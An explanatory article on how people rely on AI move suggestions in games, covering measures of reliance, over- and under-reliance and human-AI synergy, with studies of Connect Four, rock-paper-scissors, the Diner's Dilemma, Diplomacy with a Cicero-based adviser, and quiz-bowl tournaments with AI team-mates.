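# Human reliance on AI move suggestions in collaborative games

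## What joint play with an AI is, and how reliance is measured

In joint play, a person and an AI system both contribute to the moves or results of one side or group. For example, in Connect Four, two players drop discs into an upright grid and try to line up four. A player chooses the third column, and the screen then shows that an AI agent recommends the fifth. The player can stay with the third, switch to the fifth or pick another before dropping the disc. Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), in *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents’ Advice?*, had people play ten games this way.

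The fifth column is the AI's suggestion, a move or answer that the human may take, change or refuse. The third column is the player's first choice, the move the player gives before seeing the suggestion. Decision rights are the rules for which partner may propose, choose, veto or carry out a move. In the Connect Four experiment, the AI could only propose moves.

The same AI can be given different amounts of control over play. Diplomacy is a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest in which players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. Cicero, an AI agent from Meta, plays it independently, sending messages to the other players and submitting its own orders. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus, which suggests messages and orders to a human player,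 who decides whether to use them. In the trivia tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI team-mates buzz in by themselves on one type of question, while on another the human players see the AI's answers, confidence scores and explanations. The human experiment in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a chess study, assumes that players follow every recommendation exactly. This is reasonable for testing which moves are worth recommending, but it excludes the question of reliance, which arises only when players are free to refuse a recommendation.

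In chess, the suggestions usually come from an engine, a program that evaluates positions and picks moves. The engine Stockfish is far stronger than Deep Blue, the machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes how Stockfish is used on the website Lichess to score every move of a finished game and show which move would have been best. Players' strength is measured by Elo rating, and only the difference between two ratings matters. A player rated D points above an opponent can expect to take 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the available points, with a draw worth half a point. This expected share is 0.50 for equal ratings, about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points, and about 0.91 for a lead of 400.

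### Why researchers use games

A chess player can check a move with an engine within seconds, while a doctor who overrules a diagnostic program may wait months to learn who was right, or never find out. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, and they argue that few other fields combine formal rules, mature human expertise, superhuman machines and checkable decisions. Play also repeats, so researchers can watch a habit form over ten games of Connect Four or collect more than a million rated games between people and bots, as *Who Benefits from AI?* did. Experimenters can also set the AI's strength. Dunning and colleagues used agents with a low, medium or high amount of training, so they could test whether people rely more on better-trained agents.

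Research on reliance outside games often lacks these advantages. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. Twenty used novices, seven simulated the AI instead of building one, and most measures covered single encounters in which neither the system nor the person had time to change.

Games are imperfect evidence of reliance because a strong move does not show how the player arrived at it. Moves in some games are also hard to score. The value of an order in Diplomacy depends on what six other players write at the same time, so Gu and colleagues had to judge advice by the points a player gained or lost over the turn. Chess researchers have not made full use of the game to study joint play, since only seven of the 84 groups of studies on Ciancarini and Pareschi's map assess whether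 humans and AI complement each other.

### Agreement is not reliance

The easiest thing to count is how often the played move matches the suggested one. Agreement is this overlap, whether or not the suggestion caused it. A turn in Diplomacy consists of several orders, one for each unit, and Gu and colleagues therefore used two measures. Let x be the set of orders the player submits and y the set that Pholus suggested, which is always of the same size. Then

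agreement = |x ∩ y| / |x|

equivalence = 1 if x = y, and 0 otherwise.

If a player has three units and two of the three orders match the advice, agreement is 2/3, while equivalence, which requires every order to match, is 0. Agreement therefore reflects partial use of advice, and equivalence does not. In one turn that Gu and colleagues illustrate, a player running Austria planned a Balkan attack that relied on help from Italy and Russia, and Pholus suggested a more defensive opening. The player combined the two, allying with Italy against Turkey while the unit in Vienna guarded against a Russian advance. Equivalence would count that turn as a rejection of the advice, even though the player used part of it.

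However, neither measure shows whether the advice caused a player's choice. A novice and a strong program will often choose the same obvious move, and in these Diplomacy games the novices' orders already averaged 80% agreement with the advice when a turn began. A player could therefore ignore Pholus completely and still show high agreement at the end of the turn.

The remedy is to record the first choice. Reliance is the extent to which a suggestion changes what the player does, compared with that first choice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn the idea into a probability:

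reliance level = Pr(final move = AI's move | AI's move ≠ first choice).

The condition after the bar matters most. When the two moves coincide, the player has nothing to decide between and, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can infer reliance, so the case is not counted.

Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor design. A person answers, sees the advice, and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a version of it. *Explain To Decide* (2023) gives a further reason to use it, which is to assign blame when the final decision is wrong. The first answer shows whether the AI's advice led the person to abandon a right answer or whether the person would have been wrong without it.

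A player who must name a move first has already studied the position, and may well treat the AI's suggestion differently from someone who sees it from the start. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage because it keeps people from anchoring on the AI without forming a view of their own. The design also depends on players reading the suggestion. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports an experiment, using a visual judgement task rather than a game, in which researchers checked this directly by asking participants on randomly chosen trials what the advice had just been.

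Asking players how much they trust the AI measures an attitude, so it cannot replace measures of reliance, which is a behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can report high trust in a system merely because its answers match their own.

Some games call for a number instead of a move, and there reliance comes in degrees. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used a standard measure, the weight of advice:

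weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose a player in a bargaining game means to offer 40 coins, sees a suggestion of 60 and offers 50. The weight is 10/20, or 0.5. An average weight of 0.3 could come from players who all move about a third of the way, or from three in ten who adopt the advice outright while the others ignore it. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people often ignored advice. In their four tasks, which ranged from dating paintings to spotting sarcasm, people noticeably changed only between 34% and 54.5% of their answers.

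### Two ways of being wrong

Over-reliance means that a player gives up a right first choice for a wrong suggestion, and under-reliance means that a player keeps a wrong first choice when the suggestion was right. Measuring either requires knowing the player's first choice, and neither covers positions where the player and the AI were both right or both wrong.

Not all researchers use these terms this way. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied, even if they had chosen that answer beforehand. A third school, which studies how far technology dominates its users, uses "beneficial over-reliance" for cases where a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which is a good correction under the definitions above. Rates of over-reliance from different studies therefore can't be compared without knowing which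 positions each study counted.

In a hypothetical example, a player and an AI consider the same 100 chess positions, each with one right move. Whenever both are wrong, they have picked the same move, and the player always keeps a move they agree on.

| Who is right at first | Positions | What the player does | Right final moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Keeps the shared move | 50 |
| Only the player | 10 | Keeps 6, gives up 4 | 6 |
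| Only the AI | 30 | Adopts 18 suggestions, refuses 12 | 18 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps the shared wrong move | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 74 |

Under-reliance is 12 of 30 and over-reliance is 4 of 10, so both rates are 40%. The traditional view also counts the ten shared mistakes as over-reliance, which would raise that rate to 14 of 20, or 70%. Agreement between final moves and suggestions is 82 of 100, made up of 60 positions where the two coincided from the start and 22 where the player switched. The reliance level is lower, at 55%, because it includes only the 40 suggestions that differed from the player's first choice, of which the player took 22.

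### What the pair gains

The player would have scored 50 + 10 = 60 alone, and the AI 50 + 30 = 80. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 50 + 10 + 30 = 90. The pair scored 74. Whether that counts as a success depends on what it is compared with. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two measures. Augmentation is the pair's score minus the human's score alone, here 74 − 60 = +14. Synergy is the pair's score minus the better member's score alone, here 74 − 80 = −6.

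The second test, synergy, is harder to pass. Vaccaro and colleagues defend it because, if the pair does worse than one of its members, that member could be used alone. Augmentation remains the sensible measure where the AI is not allowed to act alone, or where the goal is the human's own progress. For example, a chess pupil's improvement over a year cannot be compared with an AI-only score. The two measures often give different results. The meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) found augmentation but no synergy on average.

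Both figures come from the table. Compared with the player alone, the pair gains the 18 good corrections the player adopted and loses the 4 right moves the player gave up, for a net +14. Compared with the AI alone, it gains the 6 right first choices the player kept and loses the 12 right suggestions the player refused, for a net −6. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* that, if the AI is the stronger partner and the human never departs from a shared answer, synergy is positive exactly when the human keeps more right first choices than the number of right suggestions they refuse. With the same 6 right moves kept, the player in the example would have to adopt at least 25 of the 30 good corrections, instead of 18, for the pair to beat the AI.

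Now suppose the player follows every suggestion without judging it. The score rises from 74 to 80. Under-reliance falls to 0 of 30, but over-reliance rises to 10 of 10. A researcher who aimed only to reduce over-reliance would consider this a failure, even though the player makes six more right moves. Ignoring the AI altogether brings over-reliance down to zero but lowers the score to 60.

Guo and colleagues object to error counts for this reason and propose measuring how much each kind of failing lowers the score. In the example, a perfect chooser would take 30 of the 40 differing suggestions, a reliance level of 75%. The player's level is 55%, so the player under-relies by their definition, which compares only these levels and ignores the four positions where a right move was lost. If the player had still taken 22 suggestions, but only correct ones, the score would be 50 + 10 + 22 = 82.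 Of the 16 points between the perfect chooser's 90 and the player's 74, eight are therefore lost by taking too few suggestions (which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss) and eight by taking the wrong ones (discrimination loss). More willingness to follow the AI would reduce the first loss, while the second requires better judgment of when the AI is mistaken.

The figure of 90 is generous, though, because it assumes that the player can tell from the position which partner is right. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is a rational chooser who sees only the position, the player's move and the AI's move. If these gave no clue to which partner was right, the best policy would be to follow the stronger partner every time and accept 80. A player who did so would be choosing rationally, yet would have an over-reliance of 10 out of 10.

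Counting positions as right or wrong also ignores how much chess mistakes differ in severity. Refusing a suggestion that was slightly better than one's own move makes almost no difference, while refusing one that would have saved the queen usually loses the game. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoff, which suits chess because an engine can put a value on both the player's move and the suggested one.

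## When players accept or reject a suggested move

Whether players accept a suggested move depends on how strong the AI is and how much they know about the game, but their choices don't always earn them the most points. Researchers have measured these choices in games as simple as rock–paper–scissors and as complex as Diplomacy.

### Strong and weak advisers in Connect Four

In their Connect Four experiment, Dunning and colleagues paired each participant with a neural network, a program that learns a game through training. They used networks with three levels of training and two types of advice. Categorical advice names a move, while probabilistic advice attaches probabilities to moves. Each participant stayed in one of the six groups in this 2 × 3 design for all ten games.

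Participants with the highly trained agent improved at first but quickly plateaued because they relied on it uncritically. Those with less skilled agents relied on them too little. The display format did not affect how well people played or which moves they chose.

A player can rely too little even on a weak agent, because the agent may still be right in positions where the player is wrong. For example, an agent might open the game badly but detect every time the opponent is about to complete a line of four. A player who ignores the agent because of its bad openings also misses those warnings.

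The plateau is also consistent with rational play. It is rational for a player who cannot spot a stronger agent's mistakes to always follow its advice, but that player stops improving at the agent's level. To surpass the agent, the player must either spot its mistakes or learn enough from its advice to find better moves alone. Dunning and colleagues therefore concluded that an agent's value depended on its skill and on how well users could learn from its advice.

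The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes how people who aren't told how often an AI is right can judge it by the cases where they feel sure of their own answer. This habit could produce both errors. A Connect Four player who saw a weak agent miss an obvious block would discount all its advice, including advice on positions the player finds hard. A strong agent would pass every such check, and the player would stop checking. In the review's experiments, which didn't involve games, people's reliance was close to the best possible strategy. The Connect Four players did worse, perhaps because obvious positions are a poor guide to how an agent handles difficult ones.

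### Reacting to wins and losses in rock–paper–scissors

*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) used rock–paper–scissors to follow the same kind of decision over many more rounds. No choice in this game is good in itself, so a player gains an edge only by predicting the opponent. People are somewhat predictable because they tend to repeat a choice that has just won and change one that has just lost. The algorithm searched up to 25 of the opponent's previous choices for familiar sequences and recommended a reply to the likely next choice.

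The 176 participants first played 50 rounds against one another and 50 against the algorithm, which beat 59.7% of them and lost to 33.5%. Later, 88 of them, chosen at random, received the algorithm's advice for 50 rounds against human opponents who had none. In each round they made a first choice, saw the suggestion, and then kept their choice or switched. The researchers paid 2 euros for a win and 1 euro for a draw in a random sample of rounds, so refusing good advice could cost participants money.

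Participants rejected 35.2% of all suggestions. That figure includes suggestions that matched their own first choice, which they rarely rejected. When a suggestion contradicted their first choice, they rejected it 50.2% of the time, so their reliance level was about 50%.

A rough calculation shows what this cost them. With 2 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss,

expected score over 50 rounds = 50 + 50 × (chance of winning − chance of losing).

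Accepting the advice every time raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2% and cut the chance of losing from 35.3% to 30.6%. If the lower win rate and higher loss rate describe play on first choices alone, a player would score about 47.8 without the advice and 52.3 by always taking it. Participants averaged 50.1, almost exactly halfway between. They would have done about as well by tossing a coin whenever the advice contradicted their first choice, which suggests that they had little idea which suggestions to refuse.

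People can be more selective about taking advice when the task gives them a clue that their answer may be wrong. In the visual judgement experiment reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants reversed only 29.5% of the choices that the advice contradicted, but they reversed more when the task was harder and when their first choice was wrong. People looking at an unclear image know that their answer is doubtful, whereas a rock–paper–scissors player has no comparable signal that a particular guess about the opponent is a bad one.

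Participants did know the result of the previous round. The table shows how often they rejected a suggestion, depending on whether they had accepted or rejected the previous one and how that round ended. It covers only suggestions that contradicted their first choice.

| In the previous round, the player | and won | and drew | and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice | 15.5% | 27.5% | 37.1% |
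| Rejected the advice | 79.0% | 79.4% | 58.0% |

Players judged the algorithm's results more strictly than their own. When they had accepted a suggestion, they were more than twice as likely to reject the next one after a loss as after a win. When they had rejected a suggestion, they were just as likely to reject the next one after a draw as after a win, and most did so even after a loss.

Part of the gap between the two rows exists because some people habitually reject advice and so appear mostly in the lower row. Gill and colleagues therefore also compared each participant's decisions with that participant's other decisions. The odds of rejecting the next suggestion were about 2.6 times as high after a rejection that ended in a win or a draw as after an acceptance that ended in a draw. After a rejection that ended in a loss, the odds returned to normal only if the player could see that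 the suggestion would have won.

Participants also rejected the algorithm's advice less in later rounds when more of its advice in the first five rounds would have won (a correlation of −0.29). Losing advice had a weaker effect at that stage, but over the first 20 rounds its correlation with later rejection reached 0.31. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The pattern here is slightly different, because participants also became more accepting of an algorithm that started well. Since nobody received the same advice from a human, some of the refusals may reflect a general reluctance to switch, unrelated to AI.

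Among the 88 participants, the half who rejected less advice turned down 19.8% of suggestions and outscored their opponents, while the other half turned down 50.9% and scored below theirs. The gap between the two halves widened during the game, so the sceptics did not learn to use the advice more, even with immediate feedback over 50 rounds.

### Advice that players have to ask for

Connect Four and rock–paper–scissors players saw every suggestion whether they wanted it or not. In *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), a study led by the US Army Research Laboratory, players had to look for the suggestions. They played the Diner's Dilemma, in which three diners agree to split the bill equally and then each order either a hotdog or a lobster. Each diner gets 20 points if everyone orders hotdogs and 13.33 if everyone orders lobster. A lone lobster eater gets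 24, while a lone hotdog eater gets 8.57. Ordering lobster always earns a diner more points in a single meal, but over many meals a diner who orders hotdogs may lead the others to do the same.

Each of the 529 participants, recruited online, played three games of roughly 50 to 60 rounds with two simulated diners, who mostly copied the participant's previous order, with random exceptions. The best dish depended on how often the diners ordered a hotdog after the participant had ordered one. An adviser called the Dining Guru estimated this from their behaviour and recommended the dish that would earn more points in the long run, but participants saw the recommendation only when they moved the mouse over the Guru. The Guru's twelve versions differed in the size of their errors, whether they displayed the expected points as an explanation, and whether participants had to enter their own estimates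 of the other diners' habits.

Participants' average adherence was 0.33. Schaffer described this result in a 2019 U.S. Army press release, *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice*, saying that two-thirds of human decisions disagreed with the AI, regardless of how many errors it made.

Taken literally, disagreement in two-thirds of rounds would be strange, because participants would have had to order the opposite of the recommendation far more often than chance. Participants chose the better dish in 59% of rounds, and the error-free Guru recommended it in 78%. With only two dishes on the menu, their choices would have matched in 0.59 × 0.78 + 0.41 × 0.22, or about 55%, of rounds even if they were unrelated. The Guru with the largest errors, which was right 60% of the time, would still have matched participants in about 52%.

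The more likely explanation is how the researchers measured adherence. They counted a choice as adherence if it matched the Guru's last recommendation, but a participant who never moved the mouse received no recommendation. The figure of 0.33 therefore seems to combine cases where participants did not look at the advice with cases where they looked and rejected it. It is also not a reliance level, because participants did not commit to a first choice.

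The press release also overstates the findings on errors. Larger errors reduced adherence in the version that required participants to enter estimates, and failed to do so only when the Guru worked automatically. Even the best version made mistakes early in each game, when it had seen too little of the other diners' behaviour.

Still, participants would have done better by consulting the Guru more. Its worst version did about as well as the average participant, and its best version did far better. Participants who reported more familiarity with such games followed its advice less often, scored lower on a quiz about the rules and made fewer good choices, but they reported more trust in the Guru. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these people may have thought the advice was good but expected to do even better themselves, or may have reported trust out of politeness. Explaining the recommendation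 raised adherence from about 30% to 40% among the quarter of participants who reported the least familiarity, but had no clear effect on the others.

### Novices and veterans in Diplomacy

Researchers can use Diplomacy to compare people who have never played with people who play competitively. Players score points by holding supply centres, which are particular spaces on the map, and aim to hold more than half of them. Because orders are simultaneous, players have to arrange joint attacks and mutual support beforehand, and an ally can break a promise.

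In the experiment by Gu and colleagues, Cicero followed the game from the human player's position, and Pholus passed on the orders and messages that Cicero would have sent in the player's place. Pholus recomputed the advice whenever the player sent a message. Turns lasted ten minutes, and for each one the researchers randomly assigned every player to one of four settings: no advice, message advice, move advice, or both.

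Over twelve games, 41 people played 1,070 turns. The novices, who did not know the rules, came from university board-game clubs, and the veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. Each game had between two and five human players, with AI agents among the remaining players.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

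Novices accepted move advice about five times as often as veterans. Both groups accepted more advice about moves than about messages, which fits earlier findings that Cicero is better than humans at choosing moves but worse at communicating.

These percentages probably understate how much players used the advice. A player can submit only one set of orders per turn, but Pholus produced new advice after every message, and much of it was out of date before the turn ended. The table includes 3,679 pieces of move advice, although only about half of the 1,070 turns should have had any. A veteran who negotiated busily would have received more versions than a novice who wrote little, and so would have a lower acceptance rate even if both were equally willing to follow the advice.

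Players also borrowed from suggested messages they did not accept. Gu and colleagues compared suggested and sent messages using a score for how closely two sentences match in meaning, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a complete match. In one case, Pholus suggested a terse question about repeating a manoeuvre in Galicia, and the player asked the same thing in a full sentence, which scored 0.74. High scores were common, so many messages that players appeared to write themselves were small variations on the advice.

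Over a turn, novices' average agreement with Pholus's move advice fell by 10% from an initial 80%, while equivalence fell by 8% from 46%. Gu and colleagues conclude that novices did not follow the advice blindly. This is plausible, but players negotiated during the turn and the advice kept changing. A novice who changed an order to keep a promise to an ally would also have lowered the agreement, without necessarily having judged the advice.

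### Which kind of experience matters

The paper *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research, including work on radiologists, as showing that experts tend to rely too little on AI and novices too much. The Diplomacy results fit the claim about experts, since veterans rejected almost all the advice they were given, though the program behind it won eight of the twelve games. The results fit the claim about novices less well, because even they rejected two-thirds of the move advice.

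In rock–paper–scissors, by contrast, participants who rated their strategy-game skills more highly, or had more experience of online strategy games, rejected less advice. So did those who were more familiar with algorithms in general, such as shopping-site recommendations or chess engines. Participants' actual performance against other people made no difference.

In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, people who claimed more familiarity used the advice less, while measured knowledge of the game had no direct effect on adherence. The timing of the questions may explain some of the conflict. Gill and colleagues asked about skills after the games, when participants who had followed the algorithm and won might have felt like good players. Schaffer and colleagues asked beforehand, and their question was about familiarity with abstract games such as the Diner's Dilemma. Because these games are obscure,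 a high answer may reflect overconfidence more than experience. In both studies, though, people's self-assessments predicted their use of advice better than their actual ability did.

A low acceptance rate among experts also does not by itself show under-reliance, because veterans start with better moves than novices and so have fewer mistakes for an adviser to correct. Some veterans told Gu and colleagues that the advice often matched what they had already planned, leaving nothing to accept. In the quiz tournaments of *AI, Take the Wheel*, expert players under-relied more often than they over-relied (3.9% against 1.7%), but both rates were low, and stronger players judged better than weaker ones when to trust the AI. The Diplomacy experiment cannot show whether veterans were equally discerning, because nobody can simply mark its orders right or wrong.

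Players may have refused some suggestions without evaluating them. In the survey after the games, players said they regretted not using the message advice more.

### Whether refused advice still helps

Gu and colleagues draw a more surprising conclusion from the Diplomacy games, which is that the mere presence of advice can help players who do not follow it. There is a reasonable mechanism for this. Suggested orders show a novice what a strong player would consider in the same position, and novices used Pholus's strategic ideas when they negotiated with others. The evidence comes from a linear regression that predicts how many supply centres a player gains or loses in a turn:

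points gained = constant + effect of the country + effect of the turn number + effect of being a novice or veteran + effect of the advice setting.

The coefficient was about −0.05 for no advice, negative for message advice alone, slightly positive for move advice, and largest for move and message advice together.

Drawing the settings at random was a good choice because it meant that the turns with advice did not simply go to keener or better players. The regression therefore gives some evidence about the effect of offering advice. That effect is small, since a coefficient of −0.05 amounts to one supply centre over 20 turns. The 1,070 turns also contain less information than 1,070 independent turns would, because they come from only twelve games, and a good turn with advice can leave a player in a better position for the next turn without it.

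The regression does not separate advice that players only read from advice that they followed. The turns with move advice include those in which novices accepted it, and these turns alone could account for the gain. Players accepted little of the advice when they received only message advice, so that setting comes closest to reading without following, and its coefficient was negative. To isolate the effect of reading, researchers would need turns in which players saw suggestions but could not adopt them.

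Gu and colleagues also point to how well the novices survived. In five games in which novices received both kinds of advice, only one novice left early, whereas three or four of the seven players usually do. In the other four games, novices finished with more supply centres than they had at the start. This is impressive for people who barely knew the rules, but no group of novices played entire games without advice. The results support the claim that Pholus helped beginners, though they provide much less evidence about whether it helped them when they refused its suggestions.

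### When refusing makes sense

In some positions, refusing a suggested move does not reduce a player's chance of winning. If a rock–paper–scissors opponent chooses at random, every move is equally likely to win, draw or lose, so no algorithm can improve the odds. Gill and colleagues are therefore cautious about calling every refusal a mistake, particularly because an opponent who suspects that a player has algorithmic help may start to choose at random.

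Gill and colleagues had all 176 participants play 50 rounds against a copy of the algorithm that advised them, and rejections rose from 35.2% to 43.9% of all suggestions. The researchers suggest that participants saw less point in the advice because it could only make them as good as their opponent. But that would have been an improvement for most of them, since the algorithm had beaten nearly 60% of participants when they played without help. Participants who had done better against the algorithm on their own also took less of its advice, and their refusals are easier to defend.

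Rejecting a suggestion also makes sense when the player can see that the adviser is making mistakes. The Dining Guru with the largest errors changed its recommendation almost every round, but participants could notice this only if they had entered the estimates themselves or seen an explanation. Adherence fell among those who entered estimates, which suggests that they noticed.

In Diplomacy, a strong suggestion can conflict with the player's plan. Pholus suggested the orders that Cicero rated best for itself, and these sometimes included a hostile move against a country the player had just tried to ally with. Players found the advice short-sighted in complicated situations because it neglected cooperation between allies. A player willing to give up a point now to keep an ally had good reason to reject it.

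The value of a move also depends on what its player does next. Cicero's suggested orders were part of a course of play that Cicero would have continued with its own messages and later moves. A player who followed them for one turn might not know how to continue, and in this experiment the next turn might bring no advice. This gave veterans a reason to prefer a plan they understood, even if Cicero would have won more often with its own plan.

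In the fifth game, the player running Italy captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn, because Russia had stronger forces nearby. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested replies that feigned ignorance and shifted the blame. The player ignored them and instead asked Turkey, which had a unit next to Warsaw, for support. Turkey agreed, and Italy kept the city.

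## How players misjudge an AI team-mate's answers

A player who can't tell from the position whether a suggestion is good has to rely on other cues, such as the AI's stated confidence, its agreement with the player's first choice, its explanation or its track record. Any of these can mislead. The most detailed evidence comes from the trivia tournaments in *AI, Take the Wheel*, where Maharshi Gor and colleagues recorded 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer and 387 about whether to delegate, which means letting the AI act without first seeing what it will do.

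### Tossups and bonuses

Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents across two tournaments. According to QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, published by the organisers, one was in person on 14 June 2025 and the other was online a week later. Entrants in an earlier competition had built the agents from models of that time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Today's models would probably answer more questions correctly, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The question writers also looked for questions that neither people nor AI could easily answer alone.

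Before each game, a team picked two agents, which it knew only by nicknames such as Magicarp. The game then alternated between two kinds of question.

In a tossup, a moderator reads out a question that starts with its hardest clues. The first player to buzz, human or AI, must answer at once. A right answer earns 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses 5 and bars the whole team from answering. Human players cannot check an AI's answer before it buzzes, but they can mute the AI at the start of the game or after any question, which stops it from buzzing for the rest of the game. In one match, a question began by describing a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI buzzed with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

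The team that wins a tossup gets a bonus question with three parts, each worth 10 points. Each part has three steps:

1. The human players agree on a first answer without help. It earns no points, and nobody tells them whether it is right.
2. They see an answer from each of their two AI team-mates, with a confidence score and a short explanation. Muted agents still take part here.
3. They keep their answer, adopt one of the AI answers or give a new one. Only this final answer counts.

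### How often teams chose wrongly

Teams' first answers were right 42.6% of the time and their final answers 81.4%. In the published version of *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams under-relied in 3.7% of the cases where they could have and over-relied in 1.5%. The preprint gives slightly higher rates and the number of cases behind them. The error counts in this table are calculated from those rates.

| Situation in the preprint | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
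|---|---|---|---|
| **First answer wrong, right answer available from an AI** | 998 | 39 | 3.9% |
| Team unsure of its first answer | 820 | 9 | 1.1% |
| Team confident in its first answer | 178 | 30 | 16.9% |
| One AI gave the same wrong answer | 31 | 20 | 64.5% |
| Neither AI gave the same wrong answer | 967 | 19 | 2.0% |
| **First answer right** | 666 | 11 | 1.7% |
| At least one AI agreed | 604 | 3 | 0.5% |
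| Neither AI agreed | 62 | 8 | 12.9% |

The overall rates overstate how well teams judged difficult cases. In most of the 998 cases, the team was unsure of its answer and had little to lose by switching. Confident teams kept a wrong answer about 15 times as often as unsure teams. Many of the 666 right first answers matched both AIs, so those teams saw no wrong suggestion to switch to. When neither AI agreed with a right answer, teams gave it up about one time in eight. The 998 cases and 666 right first answers add up to more than the 1,440 recorded decisions, so they cannot all be separate decisions, and the rates are best treated as approximate.

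Confidence in one's own answer has a similar effect outside quizzes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports 206 trials of a reasoning test in which 27 people saw an AI answer that differed from their own. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after controlling for whether the person and the AI were right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own ability tended to rely on AI too little.

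Most wrong final answers in the quiz came from a lack of knowledge among the humans and AIs, rather than from misjudging the AI. In 19.5% of cases, neither the humans nor either AI started with the right answer. Teams still found it in some of these (5.5% of all cases), for example by using something in an AI's explanation, but they never found it in the other 14.0%. Since 18.6% of final answers were wrong, in the remaining 4.6% a human or an AI had the right answer but the team didn't choose it. Better judgement could therefore have prevented about a quarter of the wrong answers.

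### Stated confidence

When an AI's confidence scores are calibrated, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In one bonus question, a team had to name the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and first answered nitrogen. One AI agent, Magicarp, agreed with 87% confidence, but the other answered carbon with 93% confidence after an arithmetic mistake. The team rightly kept nitrogen.

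A high score means much less once another AI disagrees. Suppose that two AIs have calibrated confidences a and b, that they make their mistakes independently, and that they never give the same wrong answer. If they disagree, then

chance that the first AI is right = a(1 − b) / (1 − ab).

If two AIs disagree and each is 90% confident, each would have only a 47% chance of being right. With one AI 93% confident in carbon and the other 87% confident in nitrogen, the chances would be 63% for carbon and 32% for nitrogen, so a team with no other information should have chosen carbon, which was the wrong answer.

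The agents' scores were also hard to compare because their builders used different methods to produce them. Gor and colleagues conclude that the scores were useful for comparing answers from the same agent, but not answers from different agents. For example, if one agent's answers are right 60% of the time when scored at 90%, and another's are right 80% of the time when scored at 70%, a player who picks the higher score will pick the less reliable answer. The poor calibration is a fault in the agents, but the player also errs by assuming that the two scores mean the same thing.

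When teams changed their answer because of the confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time, which is close to chance. This is weak evidence because the preprint reports only 11 such decisions, six of them right, and teams may have turned to the scores only when they had nothing better to go on.

Nijjar, Promnorakid and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making in Human-Machine Teams*, tested an overconfident AI. Twenty participants played a game in which they and an AI shared 30 units of resources to contain a pandemic. Three to ten infected cities appeared one at a time, and participants did not know how many were still to come. For each city, the human and the AI separately chose between two amounts and stated their confidence. The more confident partner's choice became the team's decision.

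Each participant played with one of two AIs. Both made the same choices, but one stated 10 percentage points more confidence. Participants with the overconfident AI gradually became more confident themselves without making better choices. Their teams performed about as well as the others, although an overconfident partner should win more disagreements under this rule. The participants' rising confidence may have cancelled out this advantage, but an experiment with 20 people could also easily miss a small difference.

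Even the AI without the extra 10 points had an unrealistic advantage, because the researchers calculated its confidence as

confidence = (0.5 × o₁ + 0.4 × o₂ + 0.2 × d) × e^(−0.0625r),

where o₁ is the expected performance over the whole sequence of cities, d is the difficulty of the choice and r is a simulated response time. The term o₂ is 1 if the AI's choice is the best one and 0 otherwise. If o₁ is 0.6 and d is 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.8 for a best choice and 0.4 for a worse one. The AI's confidence therefore dropped when it was wrong, which often left the decision to the human. A real AI does not know which of its choices are wrong, so its confidence would be a poorer guide. The participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they chose.

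### Agreement with the first answer

Agreement misled the quiz teams most when one AI repeated their wrong first answer and the other gave the right one. In the preprint, teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of 31 such cases (64.5%). These 20 errors made up about half of all the under-reliance errors. Among teams that were confident from the start, 17 of 21 kept their wrong answer, compared with three of ten unsure teams. The published version gives the overall rate as 60.7% in its abstract and 57.6% in its introduction.

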